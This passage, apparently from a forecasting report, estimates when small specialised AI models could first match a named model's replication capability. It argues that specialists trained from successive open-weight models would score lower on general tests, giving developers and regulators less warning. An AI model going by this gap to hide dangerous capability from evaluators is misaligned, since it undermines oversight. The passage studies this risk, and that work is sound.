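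Still, if specialising also saved four to six months on replication, a specialist would reach GLM-5.2's level on that task between about July and September 2026 by Anthropic's timetable, and around mid-2027 by Osman's. The forecasts differ by a year, at least twice the estimated benefit of specialising. When a small model could first replicate therefore depends more on how fast general models improve than on whether anyone trains a specialist.

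Someone could combine specialisation with waiting for better general models, however, by training another specialist from each new open-weight model. Each specialist would again be some months ahead of ordinary models of its size. It would also probably score lower on general tests than those models will when they catch up, so a developer or regulator watching those scores would get less warning.
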